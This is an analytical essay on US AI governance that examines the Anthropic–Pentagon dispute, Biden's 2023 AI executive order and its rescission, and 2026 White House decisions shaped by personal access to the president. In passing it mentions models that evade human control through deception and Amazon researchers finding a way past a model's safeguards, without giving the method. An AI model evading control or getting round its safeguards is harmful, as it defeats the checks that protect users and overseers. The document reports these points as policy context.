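The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, less than 1 per cent of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported when it raised money in February 2026. A ban on business with federal agencies and defence contractors would have cost Anthropic far more. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and its revenue from defence-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent.

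The rule for a cloud company's threat, p > c/L, also applies to a buyer's. Suppose that dropping the two restrictions would have cost Anthropic the equivalent of $500 million in lost staff, damaged reputation and compromised principles. The threat of losing $100 million a year for a year or two would not have been enough to make it comply, even if the loss was certain. The threat of a ban that would cost it $3 billion would have been enough if Anthropic thought the chance of a ban was above one in six.

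Hegseth had named a date and could act on his threat, so Anthropic could hardly have thought it was empty. Its refusal suggests that its leaders valued the restrictions at much more than $500 million or expected to lose much less than $3 billion. They had some reason to expect a smaller loss, since a court might block the wider ban, as Lin did. Refusing also brought in business. The April order cited Amodei's message to staff that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes" and that its app had risen to second in the App Store.

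Anthropic documented smaller losses than it had feared. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. In September, Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters. It had an interest in giving a high figure then, because it was asking the courts for relief, and in reassuring customers in March, when it publicly told them that the "vast majority" would be unaffected.

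Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. At the share sale in November, the value of Amazon's stake implied that Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion. The dispute didn't stop Anthropic from growing, although the company might have been worth even more without it. Anthropic still listed the conflict among the risks to its business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned in its filing of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so these warnings are weak evidence of the size of the loss.

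### What the other suppliers accepted

According to news reports, xAI agreed to "all lawful use" on classified systems shortly before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its own deal on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's published terms allowed all lawful purposes but referred to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI also kept its own safety software, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. After several days of public criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording against intentional surveillance of Americans. In April, the press reported that Google had also agreed to allow any lawful government purpose in classified work.

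OpenAI's deal included language on both subjects that had divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. The main difference seems to be that OpenAI tied its limits largely to existing law, whereas Anthropic wanted to rule out some uses even if they were lawful.

The Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately, even after signing with other suppliers. In early March it ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly complete on 11 September, more than a week after the deadline. For about half a year, the Pentagon depended on a supplier it had designated a security risk. Anthropic could have caused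 it serious trouble by withdrawing at once, but Amodei had already promised an orderly handover.

### Who could have changed the outcome

The Pentagon did not have decisive leverage over the two restrictions. It threatened Anthropic, carried out the threat and won in one court, yet Anthropic was still defending both restrictions after the September ruling. The Pentagon probably did have decisive leverage over Anthropic's other restrictions, since the company agreed to give up most of them after the Pentagon demanded it and had shown no sign of planning to before then.

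Hegseth had decisive leverage over whether Claude stayed in military systems. Anthropic was willing to continue on the old terms, and neither court thought it had the power to make him keep buying. Anthropic probably had decisive leverage over this too, because it could have accepted his terms by the deadline. There is some doubt about that because the government later said in a court filing that it worried Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, and Lin took this as an admission that accepting the terms would not have saved the company. But the government made that filing months later, when it needed a justification that didn't depend on Anthropic's public statements, so Hegseth's ultimatum is better evidence of what he would have done in February.

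Lin had decisive leverage over the wider ban while the case was before her. The president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had been in force for 27 days when she issued her injunction, 17 days after Anthropic sued. A court can therefore act quickly enough to matter in a crisis as short as the one in *AI 2027*, even though the final rulings took about six months. The injunction also limited what the president could do to a company that had refused his administration's terms.

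The government was less united than its public statements suggested. The president had said it would never do business with Anthropic again. But in April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain accepts its amended Pentagon contract, but Anthropic's refusal shows that a frontier developer can reject new terms when the contract is a tiny part of its revenue. A government that wanted to impose an oversight committee on such a company would need more power than a customer has. Hegseth mentioned one such power, the Defense Production Act, but never used it, so the dispute doesn't show whether it would have worked.

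The Pentagon's leverage over the other suppliers is harder to judge. Hegseth's January order made "any lawful use" a condition of every contract, and the companies that signed accepted it. Without the order, some of them might have kept their own restrictions, so the Pentagon may well have had decisive leverage over the wording. But if Hegseth was right that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, they would have let the military do much the same things anyway. In Barry's terms, the Pentagon would then have been partly lucky. The extra wording that OpenAI obtained suggests that OpenAI, at least, did have concerns. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though their companies still supplied the Pentagon.

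None of these rivals clearly had decisive leverage over whether the Pentagon got a model on its own terms. After Anthropic refused, three holders of the 2025 contracts remained. If any of them could have replaced Claude, one company's refusal would have mattered only if the other two also refused, which gives each a degree of responsibility of 1/3. If OpenAI's models had been the only ones good enough, OpenAI could have forced the Pentagon to compromise or do without. The Pentagon tested models from all three, so it apparently thought that more than one might be good enough.

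A supplier that objects now is in a weaker position than Anthropic was in February 2026, when Hegseth's threat was unprecedented and its legal basis uncertain. Since September, suppliers have known that the Pentagon will carry out such a threat and that an appeals court has upheld it, though the full court has yet to decide whether to rehear the case.

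## Executive orders: Biden's 2023 order and its rescission

In one afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Presidents usually give such instructions through executive orders, which are signed directions to the departments under them. An executive order can tell agencies what to study, what to buy and how to use the powers they already have. It can't create a new tax or crime, and it can put duties on private companies only where a law passed by Congress allows it. Congress doesn't vote on executive orders, so a president can issue one quickly and a successor can cancel it just as quickly. Finished regulations are harder to undo, because an agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons that a court will accept.

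President Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110, lasted from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025, a little under 15 months.

### What companies and agencies had to do

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. Biden used only the part that lets a president demand information from companies. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons or evading human control through deception. Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something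 dangerous.

Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a fairly small model of this kind could help someone design a pathogen. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the training threshold in

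10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

At 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, the cluster would take about a month to complete the run. The government would therefore have known both who planned such a run and who owned the machines for it.

However, the reporting section gave nobody the power to stop a training run or block a release, even if a company reported an alarming test result.

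The order also assigned tasks to many federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write testing guidelines. The Department of Energy had to build tools for checking whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Treasury had to report on cybersecurity at banks, and the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had to try using AI to find flaws in government software.

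### The promises of July 2023

Biden could impose the reporting duties with little resistance partly because the main companies had already promised to do the underlying work. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. The announcement, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also said that the administration was drafting an executive order, so the companies knew to expect one.

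The full text, which OpenAI published, committed the companies to testing new models for biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking ability and the ability to copy themselves. Three months later, Biden's order called for test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. The companies had also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the order required them to report how they did so.

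The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, and the companies intended them to last until regulations covered the same issues. The 10^26 threshold similarly spared existing models. As late as September 2024, Commerce thought it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The companies therefore gave up very little in 2023, and their agreement is weak evidence that they would have accepted rules that blocked a product.

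### Who shaped the order

Only Biden could sign the order, so he had decisive leverage over whether there was one, and he seems to have cared about it. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, report that he told his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, that they couldn't move "at a normal government pace". A 30-minute meeting to finalise the text ran to 70 minutes. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that a *Mission: Impossible* film they watched together, in which the villain is a rogue AI, gave Biden more to worry about.

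Commerce and Homeland Security led the work on national security, according to *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023). Landers and Barr also credit Barack Obama, who met company heads and congressional leaders. Much of this comes from Obama's aides, who had reason to play up his part, although Zients called his advice "critical". Labour and civil rights groups also pressed the White House, with mixed results. The order appeared to ask only for a review of police use of AI, which was less than some activists wanted.

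The argument over outside influence has mostly been about RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the US government. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, accused RAND of an "outsized role" in drafting the order, especially the reporting section. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts. He also noted that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that RAND had received $16 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Shortly before Biden signed the order, Lazzaro (2023) noted that Open Philanthropy was also paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks.

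RAND's public statements support part of Cruz's case. In April 2023, Matheny told senators that the government should use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and models (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). This was three months before the voluntary commitments and six months before the order. That September, his colleague Jeff Alstott proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations for security requirements, the same number Biden used six weeks later.

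Cruz exaggerated when he wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) wanted independent assessors to examine the most powerful models before, during and after training, and suggested that unsafe ones could be held back. The order's reporting section has no such provisions. Alstott also wanted companies to be required to secure their models, whereas Biden's order only required them to report their security measures.

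RAND described its part as providing initial recommendations for some provisions. Officials had their own reasons to want its advice, since Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology policy in the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites records showing that Matheny, while working there, had brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University centre funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. Buchanan, who became one of Biden's advisers on AI, replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper acknowledged that donors often fund people who already agree with them.

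RAND very likely influenced the wording, and it may have supplied the threshold. It's much harder to show that the reporting duty depended on RAND, because people inside the White House already held similar views and the companies had already agreed to the tests. The claim that the order protected large AI companies from competition is weaker still. Commerce expected the reporting duty to cover at most 15 companies, all of them rich, so it applied to the incumbents and not to their small rivals.

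### How the order ended

In early 2024, the lawyers Raul and Mushka described a campaign in Congress and industry to "take down" or weaken Biden's order. That April The Federalist (2024), a conservative magazine, attacked the appointment of Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, as head of AI safety at the government's new AI Safety Institute. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order. In the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, said Biden had politicised the subject and ended a bipartisan effort to pass a law by acting without Congress.

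The technology investor David Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump in June 2024. In July, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, endorsed him, citing Biden's AI policy as one reason. But news reports show that Trump had already promised an Iowa crowd in December 2023 that he would cancel the order. Unless the investors had lobbied him before then, they were lucky in Barry's sense, since they would have got the repeal without backing him.

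On his first day in office, Trump kept his promise to rescind Biden's AI order by signing the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). It cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, a figure Trump gave in the Federal Register's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The opening section of Executive Order 14148 contains complaints about diversity programmes and border policy. In March, eight weeks later, the White House (2025) formally notified Congress that the AI order had been rescinded.

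Trump issued the replacement order on 23 January 2025. He asked for an AI action plan within 180 days and told three officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). One of the three was the new Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, an investor named Sacks. He probably made little difference to the repeal, but the job gave him real influence over what replaced it.

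Fortune (2025) reported the administration's complaint that Biden had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. The reporting duty is a poor example. Commerce estimated that its planned version of the duty would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. Across 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. The complaint makes more sense if the companies expected reporting to lead to stricter rules later.

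### What lapsed and what survived

Cancelling the order removed the president's instructions to agencies, but it couldn't erase work that they had finished.

| Part of Biden's programme | Position before Trump took office | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs and clusters | Commerce sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024 | Lapsed |
| Regular quarterly reporting | Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 | Never finalised |
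| Assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure | Nine agencies had submitted them by early 2024 | Already complete |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Final in March 2024 | Trump ordered a rewrite, and new rules followed in April 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Tested models by agreement with companies | Renamed in June 2025 |
| The companies' July 2023 commitments | Voluntary | Did not depend on the order |

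Agencies moved fast at first. Raul and Mushka reported that agencies had met every 90-day deadline, and Commerce issued its survey on day 88. In this period the executive branch acted much like the single body that *AI 2027* assumes. But presidents can't count on such obedience. The Center for American Progress notes that in 2020, during Trump's first term, the White House budget office told agencies to list their legal powers over AI, and nearly all except the health department failed to comply properly.

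Turning the survey into a permanent system took much longer. Commerce published its proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), more than ten months after Biden signed the order. It would have required companies to tell Commerce every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months, and to answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the change of president.

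Finishing the rule might not have saved it. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, so it would not have lapsed automatically with Biden's order. But the Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress cancel rules from the last months of the previous one by simple majorities, and Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025. Trump's Commerce Department could also have kept the rule but asked very little of companies.

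The AI Safety Institute's testing work survived the rescission, although no law had established the institute. The Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST soon after Biden's order. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their new models before release. These agreements were voluntary, so the testing didn't depend on the order. In June 2025 Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which kept the job of testing models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. In June 2026 Trump issued an order asking companies for previews of new models. Alondra Nelson, a former Biden adviser, told KNKX (2026) that the old institute had offered the "exact same sort of preview". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained in Fortune (2026) that the administration was redoing "something it hastily dismantled".

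### Was the 2024 election decisive?

The order would almost certainly have survived if Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election, because she had been the administration's public face on AI and had no reason to cancel it. Trump won by 312 electoral votes to 226, and Harris would have won if she had also carried Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania. His combined lead in those states was about 230,000 votes, so about 115,000 of his voters would have had to switch. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, each Trump voter there had a degree of responsibility of roughly 1/115,000. Trump had decisive leverage once he had won, because he could have left the AI order off the list of orders he rescinded.

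The election had less effect on whether the government saw powerful models before the public did, because voluntary testing continued under both presidents. Compulsory reporting would probably have continued under Harris, but a company might have challenged it in court. The Commerce Department justified the reporting as a study of whether American industry could support national defence, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Still, a challenge was unlikely because none of the companies had much reason to sue over a few hundred hours of paperwork.

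A statute would probably have survived the change of president. To repeal one, Trump would have needed the support of the House, where Republicans won a five-seat majority at the election, and normally 60 votes in the Senate, where the 53 Republicans would have needed seven Democrats to join them. He could still have understaffed the reporting office or left the reports unread, but a law saying that Commerce "shall" collect them would have given opponents grounds to sue. A RAND paper from April 2024, which Cruz quoted in his letter, warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent.

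Biden couldn't pass such a law on his own. Republicans had controlled the House since January 2023, and Congress was still in the early stages of debating AI when he signed the order. Thierer's claim that the order itself stopped a bipartisan bill needs more evidence than the timing, because there was no agreed bill and he opposed the order. If he is right, Biden gave up a lasting law for a temporary order.

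Another Republican president would probably have cancelled the order too, though perhaps not on the first day. Cruz and The Federalist attacked it for reasons that had little to do with Trump, calling it a route to censorship and a project of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money into AI safety. The Republican platform is weaker evidence, because Trump's campaign controlled its drafting and another nominee could have written a different one. A president who reviewed Biden's orders one at a time might have kept the reports on training runs and biological risks for national security reasons and dropped the sections on equity and workers' rights. Trump cancelled the whole order along with 77 other documents, with no sign that he considered keeping part of it.

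## Access to the president: the federal decisions of May and June 2026

Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order was long expected, but his administration's AI decisions in May and June 2026 were sudden. On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an order on powerful AI models a few hours before the ceremony, after a phone call from his former adviser Sacks. On 12 June, his administration forced Anthropic's two newest models offline after a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Neither Sacks nor Jassy had formal authority over either decision.

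They had access, the ability to reach the person with authority at the moment of decision. Officials can lack access, for example if they draft an order for weeks and then miss the conversation in which the president changes his mind. Lobbying is broader than access, since it also includes open letters, advertising and meetings with junior staff. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes a letter from Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters, who urged the president that week to have powerful models tested and approved before release. They were lobbying, but no one has reported that any of them spoke to him by phone on the morning he decided. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did have access when Trump was deciding on chip exports.

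Access doesn't guarantee leverage, though. If the president was going to make the same decision anyway, a call just gave him an occasion.

### The signing that Trump called off

The May order responded to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April but shared it with only a small group of organisations, because hackers could use it too. Officials from several departments then spent weeks negotiating a voluntary system for testing such models before release, which Anthropic and OpenAI supported. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the event roughly three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

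Sacks had stepped down in late March but still attended briefings on the order that week. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) reported in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* that White House officials thought he would support it. He began to object on Wednesday night. A senior White House official said that on Thursday morning Sacks called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating and that government reviews would slow them down in the race with China. He also feared that a voluntary system would one day become compulsory.

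It's less clear who else reached the president before he decided. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, both spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. In Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk says that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta says the same about Zuckerberg. Both versions could be true if Trump decided early on Thursday. If Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg all called before the decision and any one call would have been enough, each had a degree of responsibility of 1/3. If only Sacks called in time, he may have had decisive leverage.

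Two other causes are possible. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", and four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly due to chief executives who couldn't attend at such short notice. But Trump had been ready to sign the order despite his dislike of regulation, so that dislike alone doesn't explain why he changed his mind on Thursday. Missing guests might explain a postponement, but Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. Sacks therefore probably had decisive leverage over the cancellation that day. However, the main evidence comes from anonymous officials who had just seen their project cancelled, and they may have preferred blaming an outsider to admitting that the president had never been keen on it.

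Nobody in *AI 2027* gets round an official review as Sacks did, by letting the order pass and then going straight to the president.

### The order he signed twelve days later

His victory did not last. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits the order's revival to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who worked with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. They met on 1 June, with Sacks on the phone. Trump approved a revised text that night and signed it the next day, without a ceremony.

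| Provision | May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government's access to a model before other trusted partners get it | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Companies' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Compulsory licensing of new models | The section on model testing does not authorise it | Same wording |
| Who decides which models the system covers | National Security Agency (NSA) | Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
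| Commerce Department's part | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |

The NSA is the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking. Under the signed text, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". This was a defeat for Commerce officials, who according to Kahn had wanted their department to keep its lead in testing models.

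*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found that the only notable differences between the texts were the shorter window and the mention of the commerce secretary. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at the firm, suggested that Sacks had won the battle over delaying the order but "lost the war".

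A source credited Sacks with more than this, telling Axios for *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that he had secured both the 30-day window and the voluntary system, and that he and an official at the National Economic Council had pushed for the clause on licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary, and Frazier and Rozenshtein had quoted its licensing clause word for word a week before the signing, so Sacks didn't win the clause by delaying the order. He may have helped to put it in the draft, or stopped others from removing it, since some people reportedly wanted to make the testing compulsory.

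The shorter window is therefore the change most likely due to Sacks. Before the cancellation, companies had already asked for a 14-day window, so they might have got a reduction without him, but the White House was about to sign the 90-day version when he called. For a company that would have given the government the full period, the change brings a release forward by up to 60 days. A company that didn't want to take part could have ignored either number.

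Sacks did not have decisive leverage over whether there would be an order. He had much the same access to Trump on 1 June as on 21 May, but this time Wiles and Bessent were in the meeting. Executives at several large AI companies had also told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever. It's hard to say which of these people Trump needed to hear from, but a late call to him seems to work best when nobody is there to argue against it.

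### How the government took two models offline

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

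Jassy then told senior officials that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) dates Jassy's warning to Thursday 11 June. Sy and Hudgins, reporting for the American broadcaster PBS, date it to Friday and say that the president agreed with him.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) describes what happened next. At 1:15 p.m. on Friday, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that imposed an export control (a rule requiring a government licence to supply a product or technology to certain foreign buyers or users). Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside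 the United States, and faced "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms in February, when it risked losing business. In June it faced possible prosecution and complied within about four hours. The government therefore had a power over frontier developers that an ordinary customer lacks. This supports the claim in *AI 2027* that the executive branch could stop a leading AI company if it wanted to.

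Over the next two weeks, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in the talks. His letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could approve its users one by one.

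The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to major new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for testing them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

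### Why officials acted

People involved in the decision have given several explanations, which imply different answers about who was decisive.

| Explanation | Who gave it | Whose decision mattered if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reported a way past the safeguards | People familiar with the talks | Jassy's, unless someone else would have raised the problem |
| Anthropic refused to fix the problem | Sacks | Amodei's |
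| A China-linked group may have gained access to Mythos | An anonymous source | Officials', perhaps whatever Amazon did |
| Foreign military intelligence services might use the models | Lutnick's letter | Officials' |
| The government had made its own assessment of the risk | The head of export controls | Officials' |

The Inquirer reported that several technology companies had spoken to the White House about the security problem, but several of the paper's sources said Jassy's message was the most influential. Officials told the paper that a separate Amazon document was misleading because OpenAI's best model had the same worrying abilities. Anthropic later tested a range of models, including some of its own much weaker ones, and found that they could produce the results in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts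 supported its position in an open letter.

Sacks wrote on 13 June that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this and said Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. The two accounts of Amodei's response are closer than they sound. Nolan reports that Amodei argued on the phone that the problem was narrow, and officials who wanted the model offline within 90 minutes could easily have taken this as a refusal.

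The explanation based on Chinese access has the least support. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, attributes it to one person familiar with the matter and couldn't establish which organisation had gained access or how. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about Fable 5 and the controls. But officials had worried about something similar a few weeks earlier, when Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, writes that officials considered export controls then, but held off after Anthropic ended the company's access.

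Critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth encouraged this suspicion by celebrating the directive, though Sacks denied any connection. An official said that other companies' models weren't subject to controls because they hadn't reached Mythos's level. The White House and intelligence officials were also promoting a classified contract between Anthropic and the NSA, which suggests that punishment was not their only aim.

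### Whether Jassy had decisive leverage

Jassy probably had decisive leverage over the timing of the directive. The government had already tested Fable 5 and, according to the Inquirer, found no significant cause for concern, but it demanded the model's withdrawal three days after the release. In between, officials are known to have received only one new piece of evidence about the safeguards, Amazon's report. If another company's warning would have been enough, Jassy's degree of responsibility falls to 1/2, but nobody has named such a company or described its warning.

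Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, denied in July that the decision had been "based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reported that he told a House committee it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which is also part of the Commerce Department. The department had tested Fable 5 before its release. Kessler had reason to play down the influence of a company that competes with Anthropic. His denial would be more convincing if the department had published an assessment made between 9 and 12 June.

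Jassy had much less leverage over the form of the government's response. Officials had considered export controls before Amazon said anything, and the White House had also stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. They were looking for ways to control who used these models, and Amazon's report gave them an opportunity to act. Without it, they might well have acted after the next security scare. The published accounts don't suggest that Jassy asked for a worldwide ban.

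It's also unclear whether Jassy approached officials or they approached him. Politico quoted a source saying the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, and Amazon said governments often consult it about security risks. If the government did ask, Jassy didn't need special access to be heard, though he could still have changed the outcome by giving a milder answer.

What Jassy wanted cannot be inferred from Amazon's interests, because they conflicted. As Anthropic's investor and supplier, Amazon lost money when the models went offline. But it also competes with Anthropic, and it had its own cloud customers to protect from hackers. Jassy's warning deserves some suspicion because it came from a competitor, but less than if it had not also hurt Amazon's own investment.

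Anthropic trained the new safety filter in response to Amazon's warning. But Amazon went to the government and didn't use its rights as an investor, and Anthropic might have trained the filter just as quickly after a private report.

Amodei may have had decisive leverage too. Officials had dropped the idea of controls over the South Korean company once Anthropic did what they wanted, and Sacks said they issued the June directive reluctantly. If Amodei had withdrawn Fable 5 by 2:45 p.m., he would probably have avoided a formal order. The public would still have lost the model that afternoon, so he had leverage over its availability only if officials would have accepted a promise to fix the safeguards while people kept using it. Accounts conflict on whether they offered him that choice.

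The NSA apparently had no say in the directive, even though Trump's order ten days earlier had made its director responsible for deciding which models needed special attention. The Inquirer reported that NSA officials were not involved. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up the testing system, so the system wasn't due until 1 August.

### A legal basis that the government kept private

Lutnick's directive was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The department can send such a letter without public consultation and, according to Kessler, without sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg published it four days later.

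Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with both provisions the letter cited. One covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick restricted access for foreigners everywhere. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an expert told Reuters that the department had never used it.

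It's also doubtful that using an AI model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's computers. Under the department's rules, potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. He still thinks the government's authority was plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. That argument better supports blocking dangerous answers than blocking every foreign user.

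These doubts affect how much leverage the government had. If a judge would have suspended the directive within weeks, as Lin suspended the wider ban on Anthropic, the government's power lay mainly in the harm Anthropic would suffer while waiting for a ruling. Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate, and had its models back in less than three weeks. Another company sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

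The secrecy also makes the counterfactual test harder to apply, because without a published finding, outsiders can't tell what evidence would have changed Lutnick's mind or whether Amazon's report was necessary. Four House members from both parties sent him twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), including which technical evaluations he had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access. If a company has no clear criteria that it could meet by sending test results to the responsible office, it has more reason to look for someone who can call the White House.

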